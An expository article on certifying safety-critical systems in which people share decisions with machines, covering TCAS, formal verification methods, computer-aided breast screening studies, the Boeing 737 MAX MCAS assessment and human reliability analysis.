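# Formal methods for certifying systems in which people and machines share decisions

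## What certification requires, and what changes when people share the decisions

Many safety-critical systems divide decisions between a person and a machine. For example, a pilot shares decisions with a collision-avoidance computer, a driver with an automated car, and a radiologist with software that marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray. Before such a system enters service, an authority often has to certify it, which means officially finding, from evidence, that it meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. Formal methods can supply some of that evidence. A formal method is a way to describe a system mathematically and determine, by proof or exhaustive calculation, whether it has a stated property. When people share the decisions, the description has to include them too, and a proof's value as evidence depends largely on how well it describes them.

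Airliners carry TCAS II, a computer that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and works out whether one of them is on a collision course. It can issue a traffic advisory, which only draws the pilot's attention to the other aircraft, or a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. Under official guidance summarised by the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2026), pilots may not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, but they must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against the instructions of air traffic control.

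When "climb" appears, the computer has chosen the manoeuvre and the pilot has to fly it. The pilot is the operator, the person who shares decisions with the machine, and whether the two aircraft miss each other depends on both. Any mathematical description of the encounter therefore needs a human model, which describes what the operator may do, how soon and how often. The safety argument depends on a human-response assumption, "the pilot starts to climb within five seconds", which no proof about the computer can establish.

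### Reliability, safety and mission performance

A system is reliable if it works as specified, and safe if it causes no harm. Mission performance is whether the system achieves its task, which for an airliner means getting its passengers to their destination. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* covers the collision of a regional jet and a US Army helicopter on 29 January 2025, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory. The NTSB (2026) found that it had worked as designed, since TCAS withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb. Such a limit exists partly because a sudden manoeuvre close to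 the ground is itself dangerous, and it would be wrong to blame the accident on TCAS. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, a trade-press summary, the investigators found that the main causes were the design of the airspace and heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. Still, a reliable device gave no instruction before a fatal collision, because the altitude limit marks an edge of its operating domain, the conditions within which a system is designed, and claimed, to be safe.

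Conversely, a TCAS unit that breaks down every week and reports each failure is unreliable, but the flights continue under air traffic control, probably without harm. An airline that turned back at every traffic advisory would avoid some collisions but get few passengers to their destinations. A pilot who ignores a TCAS instruction to climb, misses the other aircraft by luck and lands on time has completed the mission without flying safely.

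A system can fail even when each of its parts is reliable. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe a self-driving vehicle with a path planner, a safety system that braked hard when the vehicle strayed from its path towards an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the mechanism. Each part was simple and worked as intended. But on a tight turn facing a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the vehicle stray, the safety system slowed it down, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

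### What a certificate claims

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way for a manufacturer to show that the systems of a large aeroplane are safe enough. The manufacturer lists the failure conditions, meaning the harmful situations that failures or errors could cause, and sorts them by severity. Conditions with more severe effects must be less likely to occur.

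| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
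| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last row is the well-known target of one in a billion flight hours. It applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately and is based on rough estimates. In the 1960s the British authority, preparing to certify Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. The authority later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

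The FAA treats the number as a guideline, so a calculated result within a factor of three of it can pass. But the FAA can also refuse a design that meets the number if experience indicates that the failure does occur, and it generally allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. No feasible amount of testing could confirm rates this low directly, so manufacturers calculate them from component failure rates. For software, which does not wear out, the FAA relies on disciplined development under standards such as DO-178.

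The resulting claim holds only for an aircraft that the manufacturer builds to the approved design and that the airline maintains and operates by approved procedures. Pilots enter the calculation through those procedures. A manufacturer may take credit for a pilot's corrective action after a failure, but it must verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA says that putting probabilities on crew errors is "not currently considered feasible". The analyst may instead count the action as done if the warning is recognisable and the workload tolerable.

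Suppose, for example, that a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and is catastrophic unless the pilot corrects it. The fault adds nothing to the total if pilots always correct it, but if one pilot in a thousand fails to, it causes a catastrophe at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the allowance. The FAA requires manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew act late or not at all, and does not let them substitute crew action for sound design. Complex cases may also need simulator or flight tests. These safeguards all rely on expert judgement, however, and none of them includes a pilot error rate in the calculation.

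### Describing the encounter mathematically

A fault tree begins with the accident and works down to its causes. For TCAS the top event might be "no instruction reaches the pilot", which happens if the computer fails, or if the display and the loudspeaker both fail. When either of two rare causes is enough, the combined probability is roughly the sum of their probabilities, and when both are necessary, it is the product. In an FAA example, a hidden fault present with probability 1/1000 and a second failure at 10⁻⁶ per hour give a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Multiplying is valid only if the two are independent. If a manufacturer cannot show independence, the FAA counts the failures as one. The possible shared causes it lists include lost power supplies and sensors that feed several systems.

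Fault trees handle order and timing poorly. A state machine, or transition system, lists the situations a system can be in, such as "no threat", "climb displayed", "climbing" and "clear of conflict", and the steps between them. It records that the pilot can go from "climb displayed" to "climbing", but not how likely that is.

A Markov chain assigns a probability to each step. If a pilot who sees "climb" starts to climb in any second with probability 0.3, the chance of no response after five seconds is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model assumes that the next step depends only on the present state. This assumption is reasonable for many electronic components but doubtful for a pilot, whose response may depend on the last three false alarms. Adding those alarms to the state makes the model larger and requires more numbers to be measured.

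A Markov decision process includes choices as well as chance. Each second the computer picks "wait", "climb" or "descend", and each option leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. Waiting, for example, might avoid a needless alarm or leave the pilot too little time. An algorithm can then find the best policy. When nobody can put a probability on what the pilot will do, the analyst can treat the pilot's behaviour as a choice too and calculate the worst case. But the worst pilot the model allows may ignore every instruction, in which case no computer can pass the analysis.

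The requirement itself also needs a precise form, for which engineers mostly use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. One such property is

G (climb displayed → F≤5 climbing)

where G means "always" and F≤5 means "within five seconds". It says that whenever "climb" appears, the aircraft is climbing within five seconds.

### What the two kinds of proof deliver

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state for a violation of the property. It either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. If the state machine allows the pilot to do nothing in any given second, the model checker will return a run in which "climb" stays on the display and the pilot never moves. If the state machine no longer allows the pilot to do nothing after the fifth second, the model checker will confirm that the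 property holds. The computer and the aircraft are the same in both cases; only the assumption about how the pilot responds differs.

In probabilistic model checking, the tool instead uses a Markov model to calculate the probability that the property holds, either exactly or within bounds. Both kinds of model checking are limited by the number of states, because even forty on-off components have about a trillion combinations.

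Theorem proving replaces the search with machine-checked logical proof, which can cover infinitely many states and continuous motion. A toy version fits in a few lines. The other aircraft flies level at the pilot's own height and will pass in *T* seconds. The pilot reacts after *d* seconds, where *d* is less than *T*, and then climbs at *v* feet per second. The vertical gap at the moment of passing is *v*(*T* − *d*), so a gap of at least *s* feet requires

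*d* ≤ *T* − *s*/*v*.

With 25 seconds to go, a pilot who must climb 400 feet at 25 feet per second needs 16 seconds for the climb and has nine seconds to react, ignoring the time the aircraft takes to build up its climb. The inequality holds for every combination of times and speeds, which no search could check one by one. It doesn't show whether pilots actually react within nine seconds.

Model checking is much more common than theorem proving, at least in research on robots. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 181 papers and found model checking in 130 and theorem proving in 18. Both methods lead to conclusions about a model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system". They think the largest barrier to certification is making sure that the assumptions of the earlier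 engineering stages agree with the formal model.

That agreement needs its own evidence, which is usually set out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the climb instruction, the top claim might be that collisions will be acceptably rare in a given airspace. The supporting evidence would include a proof that the software selects the right manoeuvre, a fault tree for the hardware, and simulator records showing how fast pilots respond. The proof supports only one branch of the argument, so a weak simulator study can leave the top claim unsupported even when the proof is correct. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe an underwater vehicle for inspecting pipes. Its engineers broke down the mission objective partly in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing such arguments as linked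 claims and evidence. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues regard the assurance of autonomous systems in general as an unresolved problem.

### Four roles for the operator

The assumptions a safety case must make about the operator depend on how people and machines divide the work. With TCAS as described so far, the pilot decides whether to follow the machine's advice, but has little to decide because the advice must be obeyed at once. Clinicians usually have more freedom. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments that suggests diagnoses and tests and leaves the final judgement to the clinician. When a person decides on machine advice, the safety case must include assumptions about how often people accept good advice, how often they reject bad advice, and how quickly they do so.

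Suppose instead that the autopilot flies the climb while the pilot supervises, ready to disconnect it. The assumption is now that a pilot who has seen a thousand correct manoeuvres will still be attentive enough to notice a wrong one.

An operator acting as fallback does not have to monitor the system constantly. The machine deals with other aircraft alone until it reaches the limit of its operating domain, then hands control to a pilot who may have been busy with something else. The certification argument therefore depends on how long a person takes to understand the situation and act well in it.

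The machine may also override the pilot and climb regardless of what the pilot does with the controls. The pilot then doesn't have to respond quickly, but the designer still needs a model of pilot behavior in the seconds before the override, because taking control from someone who was already avoiding the danger can create a new one. One person can have several of these roles in a single flight, so the model has to be based on what the person is doing at each moment rather than on their job title.

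### Why the operator is hard to model

An engineer can check a computer against its specification, but a pilot has training and procedures, which describe what the pilot should do. A proof that uses them as the human model covers only pilots who follow them. Engineers would have to measure the Markov chain's probability of 0.3 per second on particular pilots in realistic conditions, although most of those pilots would know they were in a simulator.

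Even a good measurement may not last, because people adapt to the machine. Pilots may start responding more slowly if TCAS gives many needless alarms, or stop looking out of the window if it is nearly always right. The 0.3 therefore applies to pilots using this version of TCAS, and can become out of date when TCAS is improved. With most hardware, by contrast, an engineer can replace one component and keep the failure rates of the rest.

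People and machines also tend to fail together. Suppose the computer gives a wrong instruction in one encounter in a thousand, and pilots overlook one error in a hundred overall. Multiplying these rates gives one uncorrected error in 100,000 encounters. But if a faulty altitude sensor causes the error and also feeds the pilot's display, the pilot sees the same wrong height as the computer and has little reason to object. If pilots overlook half of these errors, and most of the computer's errors are of this kind, the true rate is close to one in 2,000, about fifty times worse. Calculating it requires measuring how often pilots err when the machine has already erred, which separate tests of the pilot and the machine cannot do.

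## Breast screening with computer prompts: the reliability of a reader and an aid together

In breast screening, a reader and a computer aid can both miss the same cancer without sharing a faulty part, because some cancers are hard for both to see. The reader, usually a radiologist, examines a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The aid analyses a digital copy of the mammogram and marks suspicious areas with prompts. Because the reader makes the decision, the pair misses a cancer whenever the reader does not recall a woman who has one, even if the aid marked it.

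A group at City University London studied such pairs in the early 2000s, treating the reader and the aid as two components of one system. The aid was R2 ImageChecker, which in earlier evaluations marked up to 90% of cancers but also averaged two prompts per case, many of them false. It was meant to help readers notice things. Readers were instructed to examine the film first, then check the prompted areas and judge for themselves what each one was. They were not meant to take the absence of prompts as a sign that the film was normal.

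### The probability that the pair misses a cancer

Consider only women who have cancer. The aid either prompts the cancer or misses it, and the reader can go wrong in both situations. The two situations never overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(pair misses) = P(aid misses) × P(reader misses, given that the aid missed) + P(aid prompts) × P(reader misses, given a prompt)

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, based their analysis on this formula. They first considered a simpler model, in which the reader and the aid search the film separately and the reader then classifies whatever either has found, but dropped it because they could not confirm that readers work in two separate steps or that a prompt leaves the reader's judgement of a feature unchanged. The formula needs neither assumption. Its two conditional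 probabilities serve as the model of the reader and can take any measured values.

Suppose an unaided reader misses 20% of cancers, the aid misses 10%, and the aided reader misses 15% of the cancers that the aid prompts. The aided reader then misses 0.9 × 15% = 13.5% of all cancers despite a prompt. If the reader also misses a share *x* of the unprompted cancers, the total missed is 13.5% + 0.1*x*. When *x* is above 65%, this total exceeds 20% and the aid does harm, even though it finds 90% of cancers and its prompts help the reader.

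In the example, readers miss 13.5% of cancers just by dismissing correct prompts. Multiplying the two failure rates leaves these cancers out, because it assumes that the reader acts on every correct prompt, so that the pair misses only cancers overlooked by both. It therefore underestimates the pair's miss rate at 10% × 20% = 2%.

It also assumes that the aid's misses tell us nothing about the reader's. Let *a* be the probability that the aid misses a particular type of cancer and *r* the probability that an unaided reader does. Even if the two fail independently on each type, the average over all types is

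P(both miss) = P(aid misses) × P(reader misses) + cov(*a*, *r*)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same types of cancer tend to be hard for both the reader and the aid. In an example where 80% of cancers are easy and 20% are hard, the aid misses 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. The reader misses 10% and 60%, or 20% overall. Both miss 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 18% = 4% of cancers, twice the product of their overall miss rates. The unaided reader therefore misses 40% of the cancers that the aid misses, and the aid starts to do harm when reliance on it raises that share above 65%.

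Covariance also affects which improvements to an aid are worth making. In an invented but realistic example, Strigini and colleagues assume that the aid misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. With a correct prompt, the reader misses 14% of the easy cancers and 40% of the difficult ones; when the aid fails, these rates rise to 18% and 90%. If nine cancers in ten are easy, the reader and aid together miss 18.9%. Cutting the aid's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, because prompts make little difference to how well the reader detects them. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are far rarer. With a perfect aid, the pair would still miss 16.6% unless the readers changed too.

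### What happened when readers used the aid

The City group took its data from a UK trial in which 50 readers each examined 180 cases twice, once with the aid and once without, in random order. Sixty of the cases were cancers. The trial found that the aid had no significant average effect on how many women with cancer the readers recalled, or on how many healthy women they recalled. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, then separated the cancers that the aid had marked correctly from those it had missed.

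| Cancers | Missed by readers without the aid | Missed by readers with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid marked the cancer (45 cases) | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Aid missed the cancer (15 cases) | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| All 60 | 24.7% | 24.2% |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. The difference between the rows is large even without the aid. Readers who saw no prompts missed 57% of the cancers that the aid missed, about four times their rate on the others. Multiplying the aid's miss rate of 25% by the readers' 24.7% gives an overlap of about 6%, but the actual overlap was about 14%. If readers had acted on every correct prompt and otherwise done as well as before, they would have missed only that 14%, but their miss rate fell by just half a percentage point.

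The table also shows that, without the aid, readers did 43 percentage points worse on the cancers the aid missed than on those it marked. With the aid the gap was 47 points, so misplaced trust in the aid does not explain most of it. Strigini and colleagues had warned that a gap of this kind can simply reflect a mixture of easy and hard cases, so anyone measuring the aid's influence needs to compare readers' results with and without it.

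An average effect near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, ranked the readers by how well they distinguished cancers from normal cases without the aid. With the aid, the 44 lower-ranked readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7).

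The second result is striking, but it rests on only about 90 pairs of readings, and the researchers chose the group boundaries after looking at the data. Readers who do best in one set of readings also tend to do slightly worse in the next by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this affected the result much, because a reader's ranking was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers recalled, although the correlation was close to significant. The finding is probably best treated as a reason to test experts separately in later trials.

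### When the aid is wrong

Automation bias means that people make errors with an automated aid that they would not make without it. To measure it, researchers have to compare decisions on the same cases with and without the aid, and look separately at the cases where the aid was wrong. The UK trial contained few such cases, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The aid had missed 20 of the cancers, leaving the film unmarked in nine and marking only the wrong places in the other 11.

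Twenty readers saw the cases with the aid and 19 others without it. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, the aided readers recalled 61% of cancers and the unaided readers 73%. The gap was widest for cancers on unmarked films, where aided readers recalled 33% and unaided readers 54%.

The comparison is limited because the researchers designed the second experiment only after seeing the results of the first, and so could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The unaided group also recalled more of the correctly marked cancers (90% against 81%) and more of the healthy women. Neither difference was significant, but these readers may have been more inclined to recall people. That would explain part of the gap, but it would not easily explain why the gap was more than twice as large for the unmarked cancers as for the correctly marked ones, which is the pattern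 automation bias would produce.

A missing prompt could mislead a reader in at least two ways. The reader may search an unmarked film less thoroughly and never see the cancer, or may see something ambiguous and decide it is harmless because it has no prompt. Observers for the 2005 study saw readers at work use a missing prompt as evidence against recall, but found no evidence that they searched less thoroughly.

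This use of the aid makes some sense, because most films carried prompts and a film without any was more likely to be normal. In the UK trial, readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of the healthy women with unmarked films when they worked without the aid, and 9.7% when they could see that there were no prompts, a significant difference. The same habit spares some healthy women a recall but leaves some cancers undiscovered, and an average over all cases doesn't show this trade-off.

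It also breaks the conditions under which the aid entered the market. Povyakalo and colleagues quote the device's labelling, filed with its US approval, which stated that the potential for missed lesions "is not increased over routine screening mammography" if readers use the aid as labelled. That claim depends on readers responding to the aid as the labelling instructs, but experienced readers did not, even in a trial whose protocol told them to.

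### The MASAI trial

The City results concern software from around 2000. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a modern aid, Transpara, in routine screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and also marked suspicious findings. This cut the reading workload by 44%, and the screening found 29% more cancers.

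Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Its main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to show that the AI-supported rate was at most 20% higher than the standard rate, and the upper bound of 1.18 is just within that limit.

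The trial supports the claim that the new arrangement is not much worse on this measure and requires far less reading. Press accounts such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) present the 12% difference as an established reduction, but the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase.

Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the other (262 of 355), a significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who are not recalled, was 98.5% in both. The detection figures need some care because two randomly assigned groups of almost equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, but 65 more were diagnosed in the AI group. Some of that difference may be chance. The rest are presumably cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the two-year follow-up,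 or never. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. Later screening rounds should give a clearer answer.

Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 such cancers from a Swiss programme. Only 31% showed visible signs of cancer.

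Even so, MASAI's results include the cancers that the aid missed and that readers then missed after seeing its output. Separate tests of the reader and the aid leave these out. The results also include the effect of removing the second reader for low-risk mammograms. They come from ordinary screening, in which fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, whereas a third of the cases in the UK trial were cancers.

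MASAI tested the whole arrangement at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the risk scores. Its overall rates also do not supply the conditional probabilities needed to predict how another arrangement would perform. As ecancer reports, the trial was limited to one country, one aid, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a British trial, intended to include nearly 700,000 women, that will test whether most images need only one specialist with AI support.

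Another design avoids part of the reliance problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case the AI scored above a set risk level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI therefore could not influence the first readings, although all three could still overlook the same cancer.

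### What to measure again after a change

A software update changes the aid's miss rate and may change which cancers it misses. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). The share of screen-detected cancers given the highest risk score rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one, while the share of interval cancers given that score went from 45.0% to 44.5%.

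By definition, radiologists had already found the screen-detected cancers without AI. Most of the improvement was therefore on cancers where readers needed the least help, much like the improvement on easy cases that achieved so little in Strigini and colleagues' example. Although the figure for interval cancers was stable, 23 of the 200 moved up to the highest score and 24 dropped out of it. The new version also matched more of the radiologists' false alarms, giving the highest score to 31.4% of the healthy women they had wrongly recalled, up from 25.2%. No reader used either version in this study, so it cannot show how readers would respond to the new scores.

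After an update, the aid's miss rate for each type of cancer and its false prompts have to be measured again. So do the readers' miss rates with and without a correct prompt, since an aid with fewer false prompts gives readers more reason to trust an unmarked film. These rates can change even if the software stays the same. Strigini and colleagues expected readers to become more complacent with experience, or better at spotting the aid's failures. A different mix of patients or a new group of readers can also change the result.

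The hardest number to obtain is how often readers miss a cancer that the aid has missed. If eight women in 1,000 have cancer and the aid misses a tenth of the cancers, 10,000 screenings contain about eight cancers missed by the aid, and some will become known only when the cancer appears up to two years later. Readers therefore get little chance to learn from the aid's failures, and a programme that monitors only its overall detection rate could take years to notice a change. In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues suggested adding a few fictitious cases with wrong aid output to the readers' normal work, to remind them how the aid fails. Such cases could also be used to measure the readers' miss rate much sooner, although readers who know about them may be more careful than usual.

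## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment that relied on the pilots' response

When Boeing assessed a new flight-control function for the 737 MAX, it mostly assumed what pilots would do if the function failed, whereas the breast-screening researchers measured what readers did when their aid failed. Boeing's assumption helped decide how much further analysis the function needed. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

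### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or disconnect its motor with two cutout switches.

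The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down needlessly. A pilot who trimmed the nose back up also reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On flight 610 this happened more than 20 times in about six minutes, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

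Each movement was also larger than Boeing had first planned. The original limit was 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised it to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that MCAS had to move the stabiliser further at low speed. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on flight 610, points out that two uncorrected movements were enough to move it that far.

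### How the hazard came to be "major"

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as a major hazard, which is allowed to occur at a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. It assumed that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column getting heavy, and would pull back and promptly trim away the force. If the movement continued, it assumed they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for, and use the cutout switches. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

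For a hazard classified as major, one sensor was enough and a fault tree was not required, so Boeing did not draw one. Boeing had already counted on the pilots' response when it rated the hazard's severity, before it considered any probabilities. This lowered the rating, so Boeing did not do the analysis in which somebody might have asked how often pilots would fail to respond.

Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots had none of these distractions. KNKT found that the tests also hadn't covered the full 2.5 degrees of movement or repeated movements. The NTSB notes, however, that Boeing's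 pilots re-evaluated the hazard in the simulator after the design change and kept its classification. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated movements and judged them no worse than a single one, because pilots would trim each one out.

KNKT gives the assumed response time as three seconds, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives four. The difference probably comes from FAA guidance on testing autopilot failures, which allows at least one second for a pilot to recognise the failure and at least three more before the pilot acts. These are minimum delays, meant to keep a test pilot who expects the failure from correcting it unrealistically fast, but Boeing's assessment treated them as the time within which an airline crew would respond.

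The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from NASA and several aviation authorities, found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. Boeing also had evidence against them. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its pilots dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds with a colleague's help, while another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House Committee that it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which criticises Boeing severely, but this part of it is based on the company's own documents.

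### What the airline crews did

Three airline crews are known to have encountered the fault. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the crash. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. They used the cutout switches after 12 MCAS movements and about 3 minutes 40 seconds, and landed safely in Jakarta.

On flight 610 the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after the first movement began, well within the assumed time. He started trimming only when the movement ended, ten seconds after it began. He then kept the aircraft under control for several minutes before handing over to the first officer, who trimmed too little each time. The force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the 75 that FAA rules allow. KNKT also found that the first officer had a record of difficulty handling the aircraft, and that the replacement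 sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees.

Before the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that described this fault and told pilots to leave the switches in cutout. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was already out of position and the control column stayed heavy. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

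Whether the crews responded in time depends on which action is timed. The captain of flight 610 responded quickly with the control column but slowly with the trim. The Ethiopian Airlines crew began the right procedure but did not recover the aircraft.

### A fault tree with the crew in it

A fault tree for this accident can be very small. The top event, loss of control, requires both a false high reading and a crew that fails to contain its effects:

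rate of catastrophe = rate of sensor faults × P(crew fails, given the fault)

If the sensor fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and the target is one catastrophe in a billion, then

P(crew fails, given the fault) ≤ 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴.

The crew may fail at most once in 10,000 events.

The sensor failure rate used here is the highest allowed for a major hazard, and the actual record was better. KNKT reports 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off, mostly due to failed angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. At that rate, about one in ten million hours, crews could fail in about one event in a hundred. From the MAX's own short history, KNKT estimated one failure per million sensor hours, which would lower the limit on crew failures to one in a thousand events. This estimate is crude because it is based on a single failure, but it shows how much the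 reliability required of pilots depends on the sensor failure rate.

Two of the three crews lost their aircraft. If crews failed once in a hundred events, the probability of two or more failures in three events would be about 3 in 10,000. If they failed once in 10,000 events, it would be about 3 in 100 million. Three events, two of them involving the same aircraft, are far too few to estimate the true rate, but they make a rate as low as the tree requires very hard to believe.

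The crew's failure rate, like the readers' miss rate in breast screening, has to be measured with the fault present, which here includes the alarms the fault sets off.

The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, so in practice the probability of error in the crew's branch of the tree can only be zero or one. Boeing's classification in effect used zero, which means that the pilots always respond correctly and the branch disappears. If the probability is one, a single sensor fault causes a catastrophe, and the FAA generally forbids designs in which a single fault can do so. A manufacturer that wanted to argue for a probability of one in 10,000 would have no recognised way to do it.

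### Where a number for the crew could come from

A crew failure rate below one in 10,000 events is nearly impossible to verify directly. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 simulated events without a failure, and the fault would have to surprise the pilots every time. Researchers can measure responses to collision warnings in ordinary flight because those warnings are common enough, but false angle-of-attack readings are too rare to study this way.

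Nuclear engineers met the same problem earlier and developed human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability of human error in a task from the error probabilities of its steps. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst breaks a task into steps, such as reading a gauge or choosing a switch, and looks up a basic error probability for each in the handbook's tables. She then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and training, and combines them in a tree. Many of the values in the tables are expert judgements.

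THERP also allows for people failing together. If the second person would fail with probability *N* when working alone, the probability after the first has failed becomes

- (1 + 19*N*)/20 for low dependence,
- (1 + 6*N*)/7 for moderate dependence,
- (1 + *N*)/2 for high dependence.

Suppose each of two pilots would fail to diagnose the fault once in a hundred times. If their failures are independent, both pilots fail once in 10,000 times, which is exactly the required figure. If their failures have high dependence, the second pilot fails 50.5% of the time when the first has failed, and both fail about once in 200 times. Two pilots facing the same false alarms are probably closer to the second case.

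THERP's standard curve for diagnosing an abnormal event in a nuclear control room gives a failure probability of 1 at one minute, 0.1 at ten minutes and 1 in 10,000 only after an hour. Pilots practise some emergencies until they can respond from memory, so the curve does not apply directly to a cockpit. But it does not support assuming a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 when pilots have only a few seconds to respond. SPAR-H, a simpler successor from 2005, starts with a failure probability of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and multiplies it by factors for the conditions. The factor for missing or misleading instruments is 50, which alone raises the probability to 0.5.

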